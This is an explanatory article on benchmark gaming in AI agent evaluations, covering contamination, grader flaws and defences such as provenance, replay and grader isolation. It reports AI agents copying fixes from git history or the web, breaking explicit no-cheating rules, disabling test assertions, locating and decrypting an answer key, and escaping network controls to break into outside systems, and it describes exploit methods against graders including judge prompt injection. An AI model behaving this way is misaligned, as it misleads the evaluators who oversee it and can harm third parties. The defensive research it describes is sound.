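# Benchmark gaming in AI agent evaluations: how provenance requirements and replay checks guard against inflated scores

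## How an agent benchmark turns a run into a score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step, it calls a tool, such as a shell command or a web search, and reads the result before choosing the next call. An agent benchmark is a set of such tasks with automatic scoring. Developers and outside evaluators use the scores to compare agents and inform decisions about using them. Benchmark gaming means earning credit in a way that does not require the capability the benchmark's designers want to measure, whether or not anyone intended it. The opportunities for gaming depend on what happens between the agent's first command and the final score.

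### One task, from bug report to pass mark

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark for coding agents, from pull requests, the code changes that contributors propose to projects on GitHub. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. For each one, the issue became the task description, the changes to the test files became hidden tests, and the rest of the pull request became the reference answer, or "gold patch", which the agent should not see.

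Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch, and discarded any task where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, each with two lists of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests check whether the bug is gone, and the *pass-to-pass* tests check whether the fix broke something else. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Later benchmarks have extended this approach to Java and other languages and to issues that include images, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

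One of the 2,294 tasks comes from `requests`, a Python library for sending requests to web servers, and *SWE-agent* (2024) reproduces a complete run on that task. A user had reported that when a program passed the method `GET` as raw bytes, the library converted it to the literal text `b'GET'` and the request failed with a 404 error. SWE-agent is a harness, the software that gives a model prompts and tools and runs the task. It gave GPT-4 Turbo the text of the user's report and a container (an isolated computing environment) holding the repository as it was before the fix. The model could search, open and edit files and run shell commands, one command per turn.

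The agent found two copies of the relevant file and chose the source file over the build copy. It searched for the function the user had named, found the call on line 428 and added three lines above it, including a comment, to decode the bytes into ordinary text. Then it wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, ran it, got a success code, deleted the script and submitted. The trajectory is the step-by-step record of every message, command, result and file change, while the submission is only the patch.

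The grader, here a script plus the project's tests, resets a clean copy of the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the script tries once to repair its formatting. Every test on both lists must pass, and a missing result counts as a failure. Researchers can now send patches to an official service that runs the tests in containers. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix scores no higher there than a patch that does nothing.

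The `requests` patch passed, although it differs from the gold patch, which calls an existing helper function elsewhere in the library that does the same job. The commentary in *SWE-agent* criticizes the agent for overlooking that helper, but the grader could not detect this because it never compares the two patches. The gold patch was used only earlier, to sort the tests into their lists.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved, and a leaderboard ranks agents by it. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for faults. The best score on it was 80.9% when OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that developers stop reporting Verified scores. Each leaderboard entry is for a model and a harness working together, as the definitions in Anthropic's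 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reflect.

That percentage reflects very little of the run, because the grader never reads the trajectory. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) write that an agent that puts a made-up but plausible number in an answer file gets exactly the same score as one that computed it.

### Why an agent can interfere with its own measurement

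On a multiple-choice test, a model answers with a letter, and a script compares it with a key. The model may have memorised the key in training, but during the test it can't search for the key or change either the key or the script. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) identify two ways that agent benchmarks differ. The task comes with an environment and tools, and the outcome is unstructured, such as code or edited files, so someone has to write a special checker for it.

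In the `requests` run, the agent's script sent a real request to a public website and got an answer, so the container had a working internet connection. The official fix was already public on GitHub. The agent did not fetch it, but the grading steps would have given the same result if it had. The grader also has to run the agent's code alongside the tests that judge it, so that code may be able to influence its own grading.

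For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched evaluation logs at NIST, the US standards agency. In at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, an agent succeeded by obtaining newer versions of the code, and in at least 0.2%, an agent succeeded by commenting out the assertions in a test. NIST attributes much of the risk of cheating to code execution, which lets agents act on their surroundings so flexibly that designers cannot easily foresee every way to pass.

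### Exposure, use and a misleading score

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore treat the benchmark as a whole measurement process, which they call a protocol and write as

P = {E, I, S, V}

E is the environment the agent works in. I is the information flow, which covers what the agent can see and what the designers withhold. S is the scoring function, which assigns credit. V is the verification mechanism, which supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way that fits the claim about its capability. On this account, a score supports such a claim only if the agent could not have succeeded without the capability.

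S and V are easy to confuse because both come after the run and both can involve re-reading the output. In the `requests` task, E is the container and its tools, and I covers the issue text, the repository, whatever the agent could reach online and the tests held back from it. All the grading steps belong to S, which leaves almost nothing for V. Jimenez and colleagues did make one rough check across the whole benchmark, comparing success on tasks from before and after 2023 to see whether models were just reproducing newer versions of the libraries. Claude 2, when given the right files, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most other models showed a similarly small difference. This is mildly reassuring about the average, but it cannot show how any particular patch was produced.

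To decide whether a weakness in the protocol has spoiled a score, Shao and colleagues ask for three links:

- **Expose.** The protocol puts score-relevant information or control within the agent's reach when the task should require something else: a held-out file, a public solution, an editable grader.
- **Exploit.** The agent uses it to get or improve its score.
- **Mislead.** The reported score overstates what the agent can do.

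They measure the damage as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a benchmark of 50 repair tasks leaves each project's later history in the container, and an agent resolves 30 of them, for a score of 0.60. In 14 of those 30 runs it copied the fix out of the history. The maintainers delete the history and run the agent again. It resolves the same 16 as before without help, and it now works out 5 of the other 14 for itself, which makes 21 out of 50, or 0.42. So G = 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18. Striking out all 14 copied passes would have put the inflation at 0.28, which is too much, because the agent could have earned some of that credit anyway. (A real rerun would be messier, since agents do not solve the same tasks every time.)

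In practice, the hard part is obtaining S_intended, which has to come from a rerun with the shortcut closed or from another defensible comparison. Shao and colleagues had such a comparison in five cases, where G ranged from about 0.45 to 1.00. They reported the remaining exposures without a number.

The three links matter because a leak can exist without affecting the score. One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, asks for a fast hash join, a way of matching records from two tables. The environment computed the expected number of matches and a checksum in advance and stored both where the agent's program could have read and returned them without doing the join. The agent never read them and wrote a genuine hash join, so Shao and colleagues let its score stand. They still want the benchmark to compute those values only where the grading happens, because another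 agent might use them.

The opposite case comes from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks. An agent asked to summarise a book chapter opened the chapter and stopped, leaving an empty submission. The harness's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the scoring code still gave it full marks. The gap is the largest possible, G = 1.00, yet the middle link is missing because the agent had no strategy. Shao and colleagues still count the run as a measurement failure, which seems right because the score misleads leaderboard readers equally whether or not the agent had a strategy.

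### Contamination, reward hacking, submitter cheating and grader error

Contamination means that a model has been exposed to the tasks or answers, either in training or during the run. OpenAI compares exposure in training to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. The trajectory may look normal, with the model writing a good patch, perhaps faster than it should.

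Reward hacking is gaming by the model itself during a run. It need not break a rule, since Shao and colleagues stress that searching, caching results and reading files can all be allowed and still replace the skill under test. The term overlaps with contamination. If an agent finds the official fix online during a run, contamination refers to the fix reaching the model, and reward hacking refers to the model's action. Hamin and Edelman call that case "solution contamination" and use a separate label, "grader gaming", for exploiting the scoring system, so adding up counts from different studies requires care.

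In submitter cheating, the people who configure the harness can build answers or hints into it, which the model then follows like any other instruction. DebugML reports widespread cheating by developers on a top agent benchmark in its account of Meerkat, a tool for searching large collections of trajectories. It also warns that a judge reading one trajectory at a time will miss failures visible only across many. For example, an answer found in a single prompt could pass for part of the task, but that explanation is much less plausible once answers turn up in a hundred prompts.

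Grader errors can raise or lower a score without misconduct by anyone. WildClawBench gave unearned credit, while a SWE-bench Verified task described by OpenAI rejects correct work. Its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The task passed both Jimenez and colleagues' filter against such tasks and OpenAI's review, in which three experts checked each problem for the Verified set. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them.

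Errors of that sort can raise scores as well as lower them. If a test requires a name that the task never states, a model that saw the problem in training can pass, while one that didn't probably cannot. OpenAI found evidence of this effect, with models more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training. An overly strict grader can therefore make a model that remembers the solution appear more skilled than it is.

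### Provenance and replay

Provenance is the documented origin of a task, an answer or a score. Sediqin and colleagues establish an answer's provenance by tracing each value to the output of a command the agent ran, something the agent read, or text the agent typed in itself.

Replay means checking a reported result by recomputing it from saved evidence. The simplest form is to rerun the grader on the saved output. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates simulated business environments, first rebuilds the final state from the starting state and the recorded actions, then scores it.

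## Answers that leak from training data, repositories and the web

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks reuse problems that people have already solved, so the answers are usually public before the first agent runs. An answer may be in the model's training data or the task environment, or the agent may find it on the web.

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found both faulty tasks and contamination. It found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs each, though people sometimes quote that figure as if it measured contamination. Those 138 tasks make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every flaw they flagged.

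Of the 138 problems, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults. One task from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, comes from a pull request that fixed three separate issues in one function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

So 59.4% is the share of audited tasks found to be flawed, not a contamination rate. It doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because the audited tasks were chosen for having given a strong model trouble. The flawed tasks number 82 out of 500. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) wrongly cites the audit as showing that incorrect solutions could pass, when the flaws OpenAI describes mostly cause correct solutions to fail.

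The faulty tasks did help expose contamination, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had been introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then added it.

OpenAI then tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit what the models had memorized. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific detail the reply contained. Where the contamination looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. People reviewed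 the examples that OpenAI published.

Given only a task ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for a Django username check, including the new pattern for valid names and the line numbers. GPT-5.2 needed the ID and a fragment of the issue, and returned the right file and method and the exact new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for a task from the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the comment and code that the fix changed. Of the three, the Claude example is the weakest evidence that a model had seen the fix. The fix deletes the quoted lines, so a model could know them from the old source code, and GPT-5's question had already described the change.

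OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It does not report how many tasks were affected, so the audit shows that the models were exposed but not how many points of a score come from memory.

The audit recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had called "contamination-resistant". That description was at least partly right, since OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model produced a complete gold patch. But the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit.

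In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The faults were overly strict tests, prompts that omitted requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that covered too little to catch an incomplete fix.

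A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks remain after subtracting the lower count of broken ones. Even a model that solved all 531 would have needed at least 56 passes on broken tasks to reach that score. Thin tests explain some of those passes, but the agent review labeled only about 30 tasks as having thin tests. To pass the other broken tasks, a model had to supply something that the prompt omitted or misstated. It could have guessed correctly, remembered the original fix or looked it up, and the audit does not distinguish between these.

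OpenAI has retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and advises developers to examine results on the benchmark carefully. It also asks the field for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers specifically to test models, rather than tasks extracted from old pull requests.

### Answers inside the task environment

Sometimes the answer is in the task description. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports several SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the original issue spells out the gold patch, including which files to change. Scale AI and Reflection AI found the same fault when they revised SWE-Bench Pro. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe an instruction that specified which block of code to update and in which function. Their rewritten version states only how the program should behave.

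A project's history is a much larger leak. Git, a version-control system, records changes to a project as a series of commits, stored in a folder that is copied along with the code. To build a task, the benchmark's designers copy the project and reset its files to the commit just before the fix, but this does not delete the later commits. Unless the designers remove them, the fix is still in the folder, often under a message that names the bug, and an agent can find it with an ordinary search of the Git log.

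IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model from IQuestLab, is the best-known case. IQuestLab claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying gold patches from the commit history. The review *IQuest-Coder-V1* traces the problem to outdated container images that left future commits accessible. IQuestLab reran the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

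Copying inflated the score by only about five points, less than the amount of copying would suggest. The original score of 81.4% represents 407 passed tasks, and about 100 of those, a quarter, were copied. Removing them all would have left a score of roughly 61%, but the model still passed 381 tasks in the rerun. Apparently it could pass most of the copied tasks without the history. Some of those passes may still come from memory, since cleaning a container doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

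SWE-bench's maintainers have since stripped future commits from their images, but the same leak turned up in SWE-Bench Pro. The company Datacurve found the full commit history inside that benchmark's containers, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Most models did not use it, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed. A leak that only some models exploit is worse for a leaderboard than one that raises every score equally, because it changes the ranking. Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, dropped SWE-Bench Pro over copied solutions before OpenAI withdrew its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

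Deleting the history stops agents from finding answers there, but they may then look elsewhere. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside describes how its agent tried to download a Django project again from GitHub and search the commits there after the company had cleaned the local copy.

### Answers on the public web

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model, measured how often agents retrieve an existing fix instead of working it out. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an auditing agent that read 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 Max without knowing which had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. The model looked up the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web in 57% of trajectories and searched the bundled history in 9%.

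Cursor then removed the history, restricted network access and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The lead of Opus 4.8 Max over Composer 2.5 grew from 12 points to 19 when neither model could access the published fixes.

Opus 4.8 Max, like IQuest-Coder-V1, retrieved fixes mostly for tasks it seems to have been able to solve anyway. It passed about 637 tasks with open access and had retrieved the answer in about 400 of them, but the restrictions reduced its passes by only about 103. Dan and colleagues report a similar proportion for an unnamed frontier model, which copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 solved tasks and still solved 237 of them after they blocked GitHub.

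How often agents look for leaked answers depends on the model and the instructions. Jain notes that attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In Dan and colleagues' runs with an open network, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 trajectories, and in 25 of those 32 it downloaded the task's own repository.

The environment can also lead an agent to search for the fix. One of Cursor's tasks used a 2019 bug in `jq`, a command-line tool for processing data, but the container came with a later version without the bug. The agent could not reproduce the bug, inferred that somebody had already fixed it, and started looking for the fix.

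The largest study of search as a shortcut used security puzzles rather than software repair tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system or a cipher to recover a hidden string, the flag. The challenges come from past competitions, and competitors often publish write-ups of their solutions. Each agent had a shell, Python, file access and web search, and up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per challenge.

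Every model attempted every challenge once under each of three system prompts, producing 1,518 trajectories. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge by exploiting the actual vulnerability, and not to search for the flag or the solution. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure, even with the correct flag. An LLM judge and a pattern-matching program checked every trajectory, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. The researchers excluded 23 trajectories from Grok 4.20 under the standard prompt because the model had mostly stopped without trying.

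| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes involving cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Average pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Average rate of passes without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Tasks with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

Under the baseline prompt, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 161 of the 167 runs with a cheating attempt involved web search. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, only two of them cleanly, while GPT-5.5 passed 19, 15 of them cleanly.

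The 15-point gap in the baseline column, from 26.1% to 41.5%, probably overstates the inflation. The clean rate counts every pass involving cheating as if the model could not have solved the challenge, and the other columns suggest that it often could. Under the severe prompt, the same 22 models had 174 clean passes, compared with 132 at baseline. Measured against the severe prompt's clean rate of 34.4%, the baseline inflation is about seven points. The definition of cheating also tends to overstate the inflation, because Kouremetis and colleagues count any search that names the challenge or the competition, even if it found no solution. Some "cheated" passes may therefore be honest solutions that followed a fruitless search.

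The prompts clearly helped and took almost no effort to add, but they did not stop the cheating. Eight models still had passes involving cheating under the severe prompt. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent searched its own sandbox for flags or evaluation files rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs under the severe prompt, the model's reasoning mentioned the rule before the model broke it.

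Comparisons between individual models are less reliable because each model tried each challenge only once per prompt. Even between runs with no cheating, a task's outcome changed 18.9% of the time, so the researchers advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of four tasks or fewer. Kouremetis (2026) reports in the company's summary of *Every Model Cheats* that prompting made four models cheat more, but the paper itself treats such increases as indistinguishable from noise.

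Dreadnode's rates are far higher than earlier ones for the same benchmark, including the 0.3% of logs that NIST reported. This is partly because Dreadnode counted failed attempts and, at baseline, gave the models no instruction against cheating.

Search can also lead an agent to the benchmark's own answer key. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic investigated how Claude Opus 4.6 had answered them and found 11 answers that came from benchmark materials, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. Nine were ordinary leaks, such as papers that printed the answers. In the other two, the model suspected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that one of these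 runs used 40.5 million tokens. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still answered eight correctly, so the effect on the score was tiny.

### What a trajectory can reveal

An agent that takes an answer from the repository's history or the web has to issue a command to get it, and the trajectory records that command. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of this in coding tasks, including searches through the repository's log or tags, requests for the original pull request, and web queries that repeat the exact wording of the issue. Checking for these signs works only if the record is complete. Some harnesses run their web tools outside the container, so a log of the container alone would miss those searches.

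Such a trace shows that the agent saw the answer, but not that it needed the answer to pass. In both the Cursor and the Scale AI figures, agents still passed most of the tasks with a copied fix after the source was no longer available.

An answer recalled from memory leaves much less evidence, since the trajectory can look like ordinary good work. GPT-5.2's remark about Django versions was a lucky exception. If the model had added `edit_only` without comment, the only clue would have been a parameter name that the task never explicitly requested. Reviewers can collect such clues, or question the model separately as OpenAI did, but neither method establishes whether the model passed a particular task from memory.

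Dan and colleagues remove the repository history and limit network access, but they point out that this prevents only retrieval during the test, not memorisation during training, and that the public repositories and their fixes are older than the models. Under these restrictions, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised SWE-Bench Pro. That score is good evidence that Opus 5 did not download the fixes, but weaker evidence that it would do as well on bugs nobody has fixed yet.

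A fix given in the task description is just as hard to spot from the trajectory, because the agent only read its instructions. A reviewer has to compare the description with the gold patch to find the leak.

### When looking something up is legitimate

Programmers routinely search the web and read old commits, and an agent that refused to would be less useful. Jain makes this point against blanket restrictions, since some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the context around a codebase. Access becomes a problem when it changes what the score measures.

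Kouremetis and colleagues judge a search by its purpose. Reading documentation or looking up a general technique, such as a known attack on a type of encryption, counts as research, but adding the competition's name and the word "writeup" to the search makes it cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute instead gives each of its security tasks a stated scope and judges the agent's behaviour against it. The Decoder reports that, by that standard, five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs.

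The difference matters most for Dreadnode's baseline, where no instruction ruled out searching for a solution. It seems harsh to call such a search cheating, since a user who only wanted the flag would be glad to have it in two minutes. But the score is misleading if a reader takes it as a measure of hacking skill, because most targets outside a competition have no published write-up.

For tasks built from past events, a workable test is whether the information would have been available to somebody facing the problem for the first time. Earlier commits, manuals and discussions of similar bugs pass this test, but the later commit with the fix does not. BrowseComp needs a slightly different test because finding the answer online is the whole task. An agent may fairly use pages about the subject of the question, but not pages about the benchmark.

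Evaluators differ in how much repository history and web access they remove. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that deletes only the history after the original issue, so the agent can still learn from earlier changes. Cursor replaces the entire history with a single commit and blocks nearly all of the web, which removes legitimate help as well as answers. Some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost may therefore be due to missing documentation or context rather than missing answers. Jain calls the gap a proxy for the effect of the leaks, and asks evaluators to decide what behaviour they want to measure and to describe the setup whenever they report a score.

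## Shortcuts that win credit from a flawed grader or environment

An agent that copies a published fix still submits a working patch, but a flaw in the grader or environment can let an agent earn the same credit with a patch that fixes nothing, or with no patch at all.

### Eight kinds of misplaced trust

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. Most of these classes involve a grader using unchecked data that the agent can influence. They also wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, the source of most of the repairs described here.

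An *isolation failure* occurs when the grader runs in the same environment as the agent's work, which the agent could have changed. SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's patch and the tests in the same container. The harness first restores the test files that the task lists, but it leaves any other files the patch added, and the testing tool loads some kinds of file automatically. A patch could therefore change how the tests report their results without fixing the bug. Starting from a clean container doesn't help, because applying the patch adds the extra file. The fix is to run the evaluation code outside the container that holds the agent's work.

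*Trusting untrusted output* is a closely related flaw. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 hard software engineering tasks, reads the final score from a file in a folder the agent can write to during its run. The harness cannot verify whether the grader or the agent wrote the file. Designers can fix this by calculating the score somewhere the agent cannot access.

*Remote code execution* means that the grader runs the agent's answer as a program instead of reading it as data. This happens in the database questions of the AgentBench benchmark. The answer should be a list of values, but the grader converts the agent's text into a list by executing it, so any code in the answer would run with the grader's privileges. A parser that can only read data removes the problem, and the grader should also reject answers that don't match the expected format.

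The same part of AgentBench has *excessive permissions*. Its container runs with administrator rights and can control other containers on the host machine, although the task only requires comparing answers with a database. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of flaw rarely breaks a benchmark on its own but makes other flaws more dangerous. The fix is to grant only the access each task needs.

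In a benchmark with *answers shipped with the test*, the designers assume the agent has not seen a file it can easily reach. The public code repository for NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, contains all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications. Under the checklist, designers should keep reference answers out of the agent's file system and limit internet access.

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, illustrates two more classes of shortcut. For some tasks, an LLM judge decides whether the answer is acceptable, and the harness inserts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts or ends. The judge may then treat text in the answer as part of its instructions, a problem called *LLM-judge prompt injection*. Designers can mark where the answer starts and ends, remove anything in it that resembles an instruction, and compare the judge's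 verdicts with a rule-based check.

Other WebArena tasks use *weak string matching*. The grader only checks whether the expected text appears somewhere in the answer, so a long answer that lists many possible values can pass without identifying the right one. Short answers need an exact or nearly exact match. Zhu and colleagues estimate that loose matching and an unvalidated judge together inflate WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

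The last class, *evaluation logic gaps*, covers graders that check something other than success. MLE-bench uses machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. If its scoring function crashes on a submission, the grader records no score, and later steps do not treat the missing score as a failure. Counting a crash as a failure fixes this. The checklist also recommends running every task with an agent that submits nothing and investigating any task that gives it credit.

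These classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate isolation failure, but they list its main flaw in their results as trusting untrusted output. Both descriptions fit, so counts by class are approximate.

### The BenchJack audit

To look for these flaws automatically, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent (Claude Code in their study) through three stages:

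1. Reconnaissance. The agent sets up the benchmark, finds the scoring code and the list of tasks, and maps every point where data from the evaluated agent reaches the grader.
2. Flaw scan. It compares the design with the eight classes, using tools that search code for risky patterns. It records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
3. Exploit construction. It writes an exploit, runs it against the benchmark and revises it to raise the score.

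The final stage matters because anyone can check whether the benchmark awarded the points, while a list of suspected flaws is hard to verify. The exploit must start from the benchmark's official starting point and use a default or minimal agent. It may rely only on information a model could see and actions it could take during a normal run. These rules exclude help planted by whoever submits the agent.

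Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks with 8,614 tasks and found 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten, its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, where the hack rate stayed below 90% because the tasks are varied, though the exploit succeeded on all the database questions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main flaw behind the exploit |
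|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Trusting untrusted output |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Isolation failure, trusting untrusted output |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | Isolation failure, trusting untrusted output |
| MLE-bench | 75 | Shipped answers, evaluation logic gaps |
| SkillsBench | 88 | Isolation failure |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | Isolation failure |
| OSWorld | 369 | Trusting untrusted output |
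| WebArena | 812 | Shipped answers, weak string matching |
| NetArena | 5,030 | Remote code execution |
| AgentBench | 903 | Remote code execution |

Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. One benchmark-wide flaw is enough for a near-perfect score, and in six of the ten benchmarks isolation failures or trusted output created such a flaw. The number of flaws in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable it is.

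### What real agents do with these flaws

BenchJack's scores show what exploits can achieve, but they don't measure how often agents use them. The auditor could read all the grading code, and its only goal was to find an exploit. An agent in an ordinary run usually sees only the task and is told to solve it.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, ran a test closer to ordinary conditions. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without really solving them, but gave them no access to the grading code. An LLM judge removed the runs in which a model had solved the task honestly. At least one model found a shortcut on 323 tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, at least one model found a shortcut on 13 of 89 tasks, while BenchJack's exploit had worked on almost every task.

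*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives a higher figure, 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). It reports the same number of hacking trajectories as Zhong and colleagues (3,632), so the higher figure may be a recount of the same runs rather than independent evidence.

Even these models were following an instruction to cheat. Without one, rates of cheating vary widely. NIST found disabled test assertions in at least 0.2% of logs, while Zhong and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Shao and colleagues classified 352 runs with misleading scores by the source of the shortcut. Of these, 303 involved an exposed answer and only six involved the scoring process.

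*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare but serious incident from July 2026, in which agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations got around the network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for material related to their tasks. They got out by exploiting flaws in a package server they were allowed to use, so a list of permitted destinations would not have stopped them.

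### Patching a grader or redesigning it

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack's findings to test repairs. They had a coding agent patch each benchmark, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design decisions that a patch cannot reverse, such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment.

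On the four benchmarks that had held up best (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro), BenchJack searched for a new exploit in each round, and the coding agent patched whatever BenchJack found. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could no longer find an exploit on those two, though a different or stronger attacker might.

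Patching can also make a grader reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues therefore use three agents in their repair loop. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer patches the grader, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps a patch only if the solver still passes. On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors, they saved money by checking each patch against a single reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and the mistake went unnoticed because the reference solution didn't load code that way.

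The KernelBench loop cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, that rate fell only from 50% to 39%, though the success rate of attacks that a stronger model devised itself fell from 39% to 17%. All KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a good fix protects every task. Terminal-Bench tasks each have their own tests, and many can be beaten in several unrelated ways.

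Houlamy and colleagues instead redesign the grading with SplitBench, a framework that separates running the tests from judging the results. It copies the agent's finished work into a fresh environment for each test case. A trusted program outside that environment sends in the inputs, receives the outputs and compares them with the expected answers, which never enter the environment. In one task, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that a certain expression returns "ace". Code that took over the whole test environment could report any value, but the expected answer, "ace", wouldn't be there for it to copy.

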